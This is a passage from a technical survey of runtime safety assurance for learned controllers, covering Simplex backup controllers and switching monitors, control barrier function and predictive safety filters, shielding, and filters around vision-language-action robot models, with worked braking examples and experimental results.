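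Using a safe set shifts the difficulty from verifying the network to finding a large enough set, where failure is less harmful. If a designer can't enlarge the set, the plant is still safe, though slower or more restricted than it could be, whereas a failed verification leaves it unknown whether the network is safe.

The restriction can be severe enough to make the approach useless. Vlantis and colleagues observe that good barrier functions are hard to design for robots in complex surroundings, so people usually settle for simple and rather conservative ones. A cautious set that keeps a car off 40 metres of open road might leave a fast drone with no way through a forest. The drone also discovers the trees as it flies. Every new tree changes the allowed set, and with it the safe set, but computing a safe set on a grid takes seconds to minutes even for a robot with only a few state variables.

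## Backup controllers and the rule for switching to them

In the *Simplex architecture*, a much simpler *backup controller* takes over when an unverified network proposes a command that could take the plant out of a safe set. The network controls the plant most of the time, but engineers verify the backup controller instead. At every step, a *monitor* checks the state and the network's proposed command and decides which controller's command reaches the plant. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

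(Many papers call the network the advanced controller, the backup the baseline controller and the monitor the decision module.)

### An idea from factory upgrades

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to update software in factories and defence systems that kept outdated versions because replacing them was too risky. In one example, a research department found a change that improved a process's yield and quality, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

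The usual protection against faults, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, doesn't help when engineers upgrade the software. If they upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about learned components, whose redundant copies often share the same faults.

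Simplex pairs the new controller with a trusted one. The two may issue quite different commands as long as both satisfy the requirement. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the approach on a plasma process used in semiconductor manufacturing. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" presented it as a way to combine a high-assurance controller with a high-performance one. The reason the main controller is untrusted doesn't matter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a human pilot, a neural network and complex control software as examples of untrusted controllers.

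### The safety argument

The backup comes with a *recoverable region* R, a set of allowed states that the backup keeps invariant. R therefore lies inside the backup's safe region, and it may be smaller. When the plant is in state x and the network proposes the command u, the monitor applies this rule:

- If f(x, u) is in R, send u to the plant.
- Otherwise, send the backup's command.

Suppose the plant starts in R. If it is in R at one check and the monitor sends u, the next state is also in R, because the monitor checked this before sending u. If the monitor sends the backup's command instead, the next state is in R because the backup keeps the plant in R. By induction, the plant is in R at every check, so it is always in an allowed state. If wind or other disturbances affect the plant, the monitor has to check that every possible next state is in R. For a plant that moves continuously,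 it also has to check the states between one check and the next.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, size or training. The monitor checks only the command that the network has just proposed, at a known state. The hardness results concern a network's behaviour over a whole set of states, so they don't apply to this check. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof. The proof would hold even if the network produced random commands, although the backup would then be in control most of the time.

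*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the backup and the monitor both run correctly in every control cycle.

### How early the monitor has to act

In the wall example, full braking is a suitable backup, and its recoverable region is v² ≤ 2bd. At 20 metres per second with b = 5, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the network can accelerate at up to a = 2 metres per second squared as well as brake, and the monitor checks the vehicle every Δ seconds.

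If the monitor leaves the network in control, it cannot intervene until the next check. In the worst case the network accelerates the whole time. The vehicle then covers vΔ + aΔ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + aΔ before the backup can start braking. The network may therefore keep control only if

d ≥ vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b).

With ten checks per second, the vehicle could cover 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 40.8 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act at 42.8 metres. With one check per second, the vehicle could cover 21 metres and reach 22 metres per second. It would then need 48.4 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act at 69.4 metres.

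These figures assume that the monitor doesn't know what the network will do. If the monitor can read the proposed command, and the command stays fixed until the next check, the vehicle can often get closer:

| Time between checks | Command unknown | Network proposes to coast | Network proposes full braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 s | 40.3 m | 40.2 m | 40 m |
| 0.1 s | 42.8 m | 42.0 m | 40 m |
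| 1 s | 69.4 m | 60.0 m | 40 m |

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes both kinds of check. One shrinks the recoverable region by the most the state could change in one interval, and the other simulates the plant for one step under the proposed command. If the plant's response is uncertain, the monitor can compute the set of states reachable in one step and check that they all lie in the recoverable region.

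Infrequent checks make the vehicle stop too early. Suppose the network lets the vehicle coast at 20 metres per second, and the monitor checks once per second without reading the network's command. The monitor intervenes 49.4 to 69.4 metres from the wall, depending on when the checks fall, and the vehicle stops 9.4 to 29.4 metres from the wall. With ten checks per second, it stops 0.8 to 2.8 metres away.

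### Regions computed beforehand

For the wall, a single inequality defines the recoverable region. For linear plants with linear limits, engineers can compute a backup controller and an ellipsoid of recoverable states together by solving linear matrix inequalities, a type of convex optimisation problem. The monitor then has almost nothing to compute. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that engineers have used this method in Simplex designs as complicated as an automated landing for an F-16. Nonlinear plants have no such general method, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

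The monitor takes control away from the network unnecessarily at every recoverable state outside the ellipsoid. A region that must be valid under all conditions leaves out even more of these states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce both problems for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. They first find an ellipsoid that works for every path curvature. Then they divide the remaining states into cells and use Taylor models to find the cells from which the backup brings the robot into the ellipsoid without straying too far from the path. They repeat this for each narrow range of curvatures.

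While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and intersects the stored sets for the curvatures the robot may meet. On a gentle bend, it doesn't have to rule out states that are dangerous only on a sharp one. The robot has two backups, which follow the path with different settings, and the network keeps control as long as either could recover. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The stored sets cover only the conditions the engineers planned for, and the monitor needs the path's curvature for as long as a recovery might take.

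### Reachable sets computed while the system runs

A monitor can also recompute reachable sets at each check, which suits a vehicle whose obstacles aren't always in the same places. Musau and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor starts from the car's current state, assumes the steering command stays fixed, and computes a series of boxes that contain every position the car could occupy during the next second. If a box touches a wall or an obstacle, the monitor switches to the backup.

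The car issues 20 commands per second, and the monitor has up to 25 milliseconds for each check. It starts with large time steps, then repeats the calculation while time remains, halving the step length each time. Every round gives a valid over-approximation, so the monitor has a usable answer even if it finishes only one round.

The tests covered four learned controllers, including a camera network with 1.6 million parameters, in 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute each. The runs with obstacles had six traffic cones in random places. The car crashed in 93 runs, or 6.5 per cent. More than half of these crashes happened at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second, with controllers trained to imitate another driver. A longer look-ahead prevented these crashes in later runs.

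Crashes were possible because the induction does not apply to this design. Musau and colleagues did not verify the backup, which steers towards gaps between obstacles. The monitor also checks only that the car won't hit anything in the next second, and a car can pass that check and still be in a state from which the backup can't avoid a collision. (If the backup had simply braked with the steering held still, a clear path would have been much closer to a proof, because at these speeds the car can stop within the stretch that the monitor has checked.)

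The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a track without obstacles. But the learned controllers drove for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so a car that holds its steering fixed for a second will usually reach a wall. The monitor treated this as a danger, although the network would probably have steered away. Because the backup drove most of the time, these runs are better evidence about the backup than about the networks.

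### Enlarging the region and repairing the backup

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small recoverable region computed beforehand and enlarges it only where the main controller's commands would take the system. In the paper's example, the plant has one variable, x, which must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial region runs from −1 to 2. The main controller performs better when x is high, so it proposes a command that would raise x to 4. The monitor calculates that the backup controller would bring x back safely from there, and extends the region to 4.

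Next, the main controller proposes going to 6. The proof fails because above 5 the backup lets x keep rising past 8. A repair procedure then searches for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region, and finds "down, down". The procedure adds the patch to the backup and extends the region to 6, and one more repair extends it to 8. Neither kind of extension can invalidate the earlier proof, because every new state leads either into the old region or into a new set that is itself invariant.

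The larger test used a simulated car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The main controller steered towards waypoints, and the backup drove to the centre line and stopped. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds, and a proof for a new state took less than a second. The controller needed many new proofs on the first lap but only about 40 per lap later. If a second is too long to wait, the backup can take over while the proof runs, and the monitor can use the result on the next lap.

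A larger extension covers more states, so fewer proofs are needed later, but its proof is more likely to fail. In 15,000 control cycles, the smallest size setting led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions by the backup, while a setting four times as large led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions.

Repair took far longer, with ten laps taking 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 on Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment. The simulated car can change speed instantly, which makes stopping trivially safe. A real car's backup controller would have to account for braking distance, so it would be harder to prove safe.

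### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the main controller. This is acceptable after a failed factory upgrade, but it would keep a delivery robot from finishing its route. The monitor can return control to the network automatically without weakening the proof, because it still checks every command the network proposes.

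Returning control too soon can cause rapid switching. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this with two connected water tanks and a main controller that constantly tried to fill them. The backup closed the valve just before a tank overflowed, the level dropped slightly, the main controller opened the valve again, and the cycle repeated. Each switch can also change the command abruptly. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mentions pacemakers as a case where even small changes matter, and proposes mixing the two controllers' commands rather than switching between them.

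Phan and colleagues prevent rapid switching by making the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. One version simulates the network and the plant for several steps and returns control only if the monitor would not have to intervene again. The other returns control only if the system is at least a certain distance from the switching boundary. They used the second version for a small simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and must stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

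### Retraining the network while the backup drives

Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, also uses each intervention to improve the network. While the backup controls the plant, the network keeps proposing commands. A simulator computes where each command would have taken the plant, and a reinforcement learning algorithm penalises those that would have taken it out of the recoverable region.

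The rover's network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and five million steps of initial training. In 10,000 runs through a field of 12 obstacles, the backup had to intervene in 456, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 random starting points, ending a run if it proposed an unrecoverable command:

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
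| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Continuing the initial training for another three million steps helped much less, probably because the interventions focus training on the situations that the network handles badly. Retraining makes interventions rarer, but the rover still needs the monitor, because the retrained network proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs even though the test used the same obstacle field as the training.

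The penalty proved essential in a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, where Phan and colleagues compared it with replacing each bad command with the backup's and training on the replacement. After a million steps, networks trained on the replacements output at least one unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties never did. The result was the same for two learning algorithms. A network trained only on corrected commands gets no information about which commands to avoid.

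Phan and colleagues' other main study simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, and the controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The backup can only turn off the pump, so the monitor has to intervene while the insulin already delivered is still harmless. They deliberately gave the network too little training, and in all 1,000 test runs it proposed a dose the backup couldn't have recovered from. After retraining, it never did. Because the network was initially meant to fail, the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much retraining would help a well-trained controller.

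The guarantee also depends on how "safe" is defined. In this example, the recoverable region guarantees only that glucose won't fall below 4. If the pump stays off, the glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes will eventually rise above 11, so the pump can't safely be left off. The backup can prevent an overdose, but the patient still depends on the network getting control back.

### A backup that nobody has verified

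Verifying even a simple backup can be difficult when the plant is complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plan at every step, instead of proving in advance that the backup works. Each step goes as follows:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that starts with the network's.
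3. The monitor simulates the plan from the current state. If the plan keeps the plant in the allowed set forever, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from the plan.

A plan covers all future time because the plant repeats its last command indefinitely. In the wall example, a plan might be to coast for a tenth of a second, brake fully for four seconds and then stay at rest. If the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, the monitor accepts this plan because the vehicle stops after 42 metres.

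The proof again uses induction, applied to the stored plan. If the plan is safe from the current state, the rest of it is safe from the next state, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. So a safe plan is always available, provided there was one at the start. If the backup produces nonsense, crashes or takes too long, the plant continues with the stored plan.

This guarantee would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan and so never used the network's commands. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The plant always receives the network's own command if three conditions hold: the network's commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

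### Robots crossing a circle

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design in simulation, with robots spaced around a circle of radius 10. Each robot had to reach the opposite side, and any two had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers used model predictive control, and the researchers limited the number of optimisation steps so that both would sometimes make mistakes. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

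Uncertainty makes the check harder because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not correct for disturbances. The monitor then has to compute reachable sets for the whole plan. With seven robots (28 state variables), this took only about 2 milliseconds on a laptop because the robots' motion is linear.

The plans end with every robot moving in a straight line at constant speed. The monitor accepts this ending if no two of the lines ahead of the robots cross. Taken literally, that condition is too weak, because two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart meet it but will come within one unit of each other. This probably made no difference in the experiments, because the backup sends the robots outwards from the centre, but the induction fails if the monitor accepts an unsafe plan.

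In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues ran the crossing test repeatedly and found that the robots often got stuck. If any two robots were about to conflict, the monitor switched all of them to the stored plan, which drove them out of the circle. When the monitor later switched back, the robots headed in again and the same thing happened. With 12 robots, only 8 per cent reached their targets on average, so the successful run in the earlier study may have been lucky.

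Their solution is to switch one robot at a time. The monitor starts with the new plan for every robot, replaces one conflicting robot's commands with its stored ones, and checks the combination again. It repeats this until the combined plan is safe. In the worst case every robot ends up following its stored plan, which the monitor has already proved safe. The table shows the average share of robots that reached their targets within 200 steps:

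| Robots | Switching all together | Switching one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

### Aircraft that cannot stop

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to end in a motion that stays safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues simulated F-16s on collision courses, starting with a plan in which every aircraft flies in clockwise circles forever without meeting another. The monitor accepts a new plan if the aircraft stay far enough apart throughout and finish nearly level, after every pair has been moving apart for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed and are already moving apart, they will keep moving apart, because the square of the distance between them is a quadratic function of time that has passed its minimum.

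The backup used neural networks compressed from the early ACAS Xu prototype. That system handles encounters between two aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues applied it to every pair in a group. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, collision-avoidance networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
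| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the planes on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended straight lines. With 15 aircraft, the planes flew in a pattern roughly like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The 15-aircraft model has 240 state variables, far more than the systems in any of the closed-loop proofs described earlier. The monitor can handle a model this large because it simulates one plan from one known state instead of covering a set of starting states. The guarantee therefore relies on the model being exact and on there being no disturbances. Computing reachable sets for a nonlinear system of this size would be much harder than it was for the robots.

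Speed would also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft in sequence would take about 16 seconds, but the system makes a new decision every two seconds. If the check doesn't finish in time, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored plan, but the main controller has no influence until a later check succeeds. With a separate processor for each aircraft, the same check would take just over a second.

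## Filters that correct unsafe commands

A Simplex monitor can only switch between the network's command and the backup's. A *safety filter* instead replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that keeps the plant in the safe set. If the network's command is to coast towards the wall when light braking would be enough to stay safe, the filter brakes lightly.

### Control barrier functions

Suppose the safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The barrier condition used earlier to prove a fixed network safe can also serve as a limit on the command:

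dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where the engineer chooses the positive number γ. If some permitted command satisfies this at every state in the set, h is a *control barrier function*. At each step the filter finds the command u that minimises |u − u_net|², where u_net is the network's command, subject to this condition and the limits on the command.

For most vehicles, drones and robot arms, dh/dt is a linear function of the command. The filter then solves a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. One this small usually takes at most a few milliseconds to solve. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a formula for the solution when there is a single constraint and no command limits. If the network's command breaks the condition, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises dh/dt fastest,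 just far enough to meet the condition.

For the vehicle and the wall, take

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Let u be the acceleration, so that braking is negative. The distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which gives dh/dt = −v − vu/b. The barrier condition becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With b = 5 and γ = 1 per second, a vehicle 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second has h = 20, so u can be at most 0, and the vehicle may coast but not accelerate. At 40 metres and the same speed, h is 0 and u can be at most −5, which is full braking. The limit never requires more than full braking while h ≥ 0, so the program always has a solution.

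If the network commands a steady 20 metres per second, the filter leaves its commands unchanged until the vehicle is 60 metres from the wall, then starts to brake gently. One second later, at about 41 metres, it is braking at 60 per cent of the maximum, and a second after that, at 24 metres, it is braking at 81 per cent. The vehicle eventually approaches the wall ever more slowly without touching it. A Simplex monitor with ten checks per second would have waited until about 42 metres and then braked fully.

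The number γ sets how early the filter acts. When the vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second, the filter starts to slow it 40 + 20/γ metres from the wall, which is 80 metres for γ = 0.5 and 42 metres for γ = 10.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) explains why the condition has this form. Earlier work required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set. For the vehicle, this would mean u ≤ −b at any distance, so it would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall. Imposing dh/dt ≥ 0 only at the edge of the set avoids this, but the command then jumps when the state reaches the edge and may switch rapidly back and forth. Letting h fall more slowly as it approaches zero keeps the command continuous.

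Engineers can make the same choice for polytopes. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn any convex safe set for a linear plant into a barrier function by measuring how far the set has to shrink before a state lies on its edge. The cart's hexagon gives

h = 1 − max(|x1|, |x2|, |x1 + x2|).

In discrete time, the filter lets h fall by at most a fraction α of its current value per step. Suppose the cart is at (0.5, 0), where h = 0.5, and the network outputs u = 0.4. The next state would be (0.5, 0.4), with h = 0.1. A filter with α = 1 accepts this command because the cart would still be in the hexagon. With α = 0.2, h can fall no lower than 0.4, so the filter reduces the command to 0.1.

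### When the filter has no solution or gets stuck

Suppose an engineer computes h with b = 8, but the brakes can deliver only 5. At a distance of 25 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, h is 0 and the filter requires u ≤ −8, which no permitted command satisfies. The program is *infeasible* because this h does not describe a safe set.

Several constraints can also conflict even when each is reasonable by itself. A car with a slower car in front and a truck close behind may need to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more to avoid hitting the car, but at 2 or less to avoid being hit by the truck. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rule out such conflicts for linear plants with linear safety functions. Linear programs solved in advance certify a region where the filter's optimization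 problem has a solution. There is no equally simple general test for nonlinear plants.

Even a filter that always has a solution can stop the plant from doing its job. For example, a robot that can move in any direction might have a filter in which h is its distance from a round obstacle. The filter limits only the speed towards the obstacle, so a robot that aims slightly to one side slides around it. But if the goal is directly behind the obstacle, the command has no sideways part, and the robot comes to rest in front of it. A U-shaped obstacle is worse because it can trap the robot from many starting points. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and trajectories that run off to infinity. Adding a filter can cause all three, even in a loop that would otherwise settle at its target from every starting point.

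### Predictive filters

A *predictive filter* needs no formula for a large safe set. It needs only a small set S, known to be safe, and a model for planning a way there. Wabersich and Zeilinger give the method for linear plants. At each step, an optimiser looks for a plan of N commands that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in S. Among all such plans it picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the network's. Then:

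1. If a plan exists, the filter applies its first command and stores the rest.
2. If none exists, the filter applies the next command from the stored plan.
3. If the stored plan has run out, the plant is in S, and the controller that is safe there takes over.

The safety proof is recursive, like the one for Black-Box Simplex. Each plan takes the plant safely to S, where the controller for S can keep it safe forever. The filter replaces a plan only with another that does the same. A plant that starts in S, or in a state from which a plan exists, therefore stays within the limits forever.

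The stored plan matters because the controller for S may take the plant out of S, through states from which the optimiser finds no solution. If the controller keeps the plant in S, the optimiser always has a solution, because it can drop the first command of the old plan and add one more step inside S at the end.

Disturbances push the plant off its plan, so a linear controller corrects the deviation at each step and keeps the true state within a small ellipsoid around the planned one. The optimiser tightens all the limits by the size of this ellipsoid. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated mass on a spring, using a model whose parameters were wrong by 20 per cent. They fitted the ellipsoid to 600 measurements, so it accounts for all the model's errors only with a probability of 0.97. The proposed commands would have broken a limit almost immediately, and the filter changed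 them only near the edge of the safe set.

This correction assumes that disturbances are bounded, which Gaussian noise is not. If each step is safe with probability 99.9 per cent and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that limits the long-term probability of failure directly. The filter has to evaluate only each command's immediate effect on that probability, which is computed offline.

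Short plans make a predictive filter restrictive. Suppose that plans last 2 seconds and S contains only states in which the vehicle is stationary. Every plan must then stop the vehicle within 2 seconds, so with b = 5 it can never exceed 10 metres per second, even a kilometre from the wall. Longer plans relax this limit but take more computation. Enlarging S also relaxes it. For a linear plant with convex limits, every state from which the optimiser has found a plan is safe, and so is every weighted average of such states. Wabersich and Zeilinger add these states to S while the plant runs. In their example, with ten-step plans, S covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

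### Simulating a backup to build the safe set

*Backup barrier functions* replace the search for a plan with a simulation. From the current state, the filter simulates a fixed backup controller for T seconds. The state counts as safe if the simulated path stays within the allowed states and ends in a small set that the backup keeps invariant. The barrier function is the smallest safety margin along this path. The filter calculates how sensitive the path is to its starting point to determine how a command would change the barrier function's value. The quadratic program then optimizes only the current command, and it always has a solution because the backup's own command satisfies its constraints.

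A short simulation limits the vehicle just as a short plan does. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, October 2026) proposed storing states from which the backup has already been shown to keep the vehicle safe. If the backup is full braking and the simulation lasts 2 seconds, the filter might first store states in which the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second and has enough room to stop. A simulation that starts at 20 metres per second can then end in one of those states instead of at rest.

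For a general plant, the method stores small balls of states along the backup's simulated paths. The backup takes each ball into the next, and the last ball lies in the original set or in a ball stored earlier. Conditions on the size of each ball ensure the backup never leaves the stored region.

Uzun and Daş tested this on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to descend 10 metres into a slot 1 metre wide. The backup controller flies the drone back out to hover above the slot.

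| Filter | Simulated time per check | Lowest height reached (goal at 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5 s | 8.64 m |
| Standard | 7.5 s | 5.04 m |
| Standard | 10 s | Reaches the goal |
| With memory | 5 s | Reaches the goal |

The standard filter, which simulated the backup for 5 seconds, stopped the drone at 8.64 metres because the backup could not return to its hover in time from any lower. The version with memory extended the region three times on the way down. Simulating the backup for 5 seconds took 1.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for 10 seconds, and handling 6,229 stored balls added at most 0.5 milliseconds. The saving is modest but could matter more for a plant that takes longer to simulate. The example is not a complete proof, because Uzun and Daş assume that the backup keeps the original set invariant and check the simulated path only every 20 milliseconds.

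Training a better backup can also enlarge the region. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) adds a neural network to two hand-designed backups and trains it while the plant runs. Even a bad network can't make the plant unsafe, because the filter relies on it only in states where a simulation shows that it will bring the plant into one of the original backup sets, where a hand-designed backup takes over.

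The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that has to balance at 0.8 radians from upright, a position outside the region where the two original backups could guarantee safety. A controller trained without a filter broke the limits many times. With the two original backups, the controller never broke the limits, but it couldn't reach the target position. With the trained backup, it still never broke them, and the region grew to include the target. The pendulum has only two state variables, so this result is weak evidence of how well the training would work on a drone.

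### Shields for finite models

If the plant has finitely many states and commands, a program can work out every safe command in advance and block the rest, a method called *shielding*. To find the safe commands, the program computes the largest safe set with the backward calculation described earlier, which always ends when there are finitely many states.

As an example, put the vehicle on a line of cells. At each step it can raise its speed by one cell per step, hold it or lower it by one, up to a maximum of three, and then it moves at the new speed. The shield is a short table of the smallest distance from the wall at which it permits each command:

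| Current speed | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | – | 6 | 3 |

At speed 3 and distance 5, the shield permits only braking. At the same speed and distance 2, the vehicle can no longer stop in time, but a shielded vehicle that starts in a safe state never reaches that point.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events. In its experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones. The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, but it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

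For a continuous plant, this means grouping states into cells. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for models with uncertain transition probabilities. It calls a shield realizable if any sequence of permitted actions can be continued in a permitted way. Such a shield is the counterpart of a filter whose program is always feasible.

### Filters around a large robot policy

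The largest robot controllers now in use are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a series of movements. They are far too large for network verifiers, but a filter only has to check the movements. *VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-function filter to such a model without retraining it. The filter encloses the most dangerous obstacle in an ellipsoid and keeps the robot's gripper away from it.

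*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and any object it is holding. The method uses sensor data to compute a smooth function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles to account for the gaps between those points.

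They tested the filter on π0.5, a leading model of this type, in 1,600 simulated tasks with obstacles:

| Filter | Completed the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Gripper only, one obstacle | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

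Both the gripper filter and the full filter raised the completion rate, partly because collisions often ruin a task. The full filter allowed a third as many collisions as the gripper filter, but the arm completed about as many tasks without a collision under either filter. On the tasks that varied the target object, the full filter lowered completion from 49.5 to 39 per cent. It sometimes pushed the arm off its path, and the model then kept reaching for an object that the filter kept it from touching.

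In theory, the full filter should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras missed, objects slipping in the gripper, and simulated contacts that stopped the arm from following its commands. On a real arm, the filter ran 150 times per second. The unfiltered model put a banana in a bowl but hit several objects on the way, while the filtered model touched none of them. In another trial, the arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. These demonstrations were too few to estimate a failure rate.

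A filter that locates obstacles only once works less well when they move. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Model Already Knows*, using π0.5 and obstacles that moved into the robot's way. Averaged over four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in 76 per cent of runs without a filter, 71 per cent with a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start, and 27 per cent with one that updated positions at every step. Each update took 49 milliseconds, within the limit of 50. The updating filter protects only the gripper, and triggers an emergency stop if it finds no safe command.

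Learned filters have done worse so far. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters to follow safety rules written in ordinary language. The filters reduced collisions, but when they worked from camera images, collision rates on two tasks were still between 46 and 72 per cent.

The nearest safe command isn't always a good one for the task. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) try to make corrections rare. A large model processes images and language and passes a short list of numbers to a network with two layers of 32 neurons, which chooses the action. A verifier finds regions of sensor readings where the small network's actions satisfy the safety rules whatever numbers the large model sends, and a shield checks actions only outside those regions. Tests in three simulated settings produced no violations and few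 corrections, though the verifier's guarantee is statistical.

A correct filter can also let the robot into a safe position from which it will never finish its task. To address this, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, compare several of the model's likely actions and favour those that seem to leave a safe way to complete the task. This cut the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent in six simulated settings, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the original. The method gives no hard guarantee, so it would complement a filter rather than replace one.

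### Training with and without the filter

π0.5 learned without a filter, which helps explain why it kept reaching for the object it couldn't touch. Once the filter is on, the network is in effect controlling a different plant. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore puts the filter in the training loop, so that the network learns on the system it will actually control. Learning converges faster because the network doesn't spend time on crashes, and the filter can prevent violations during training as well.

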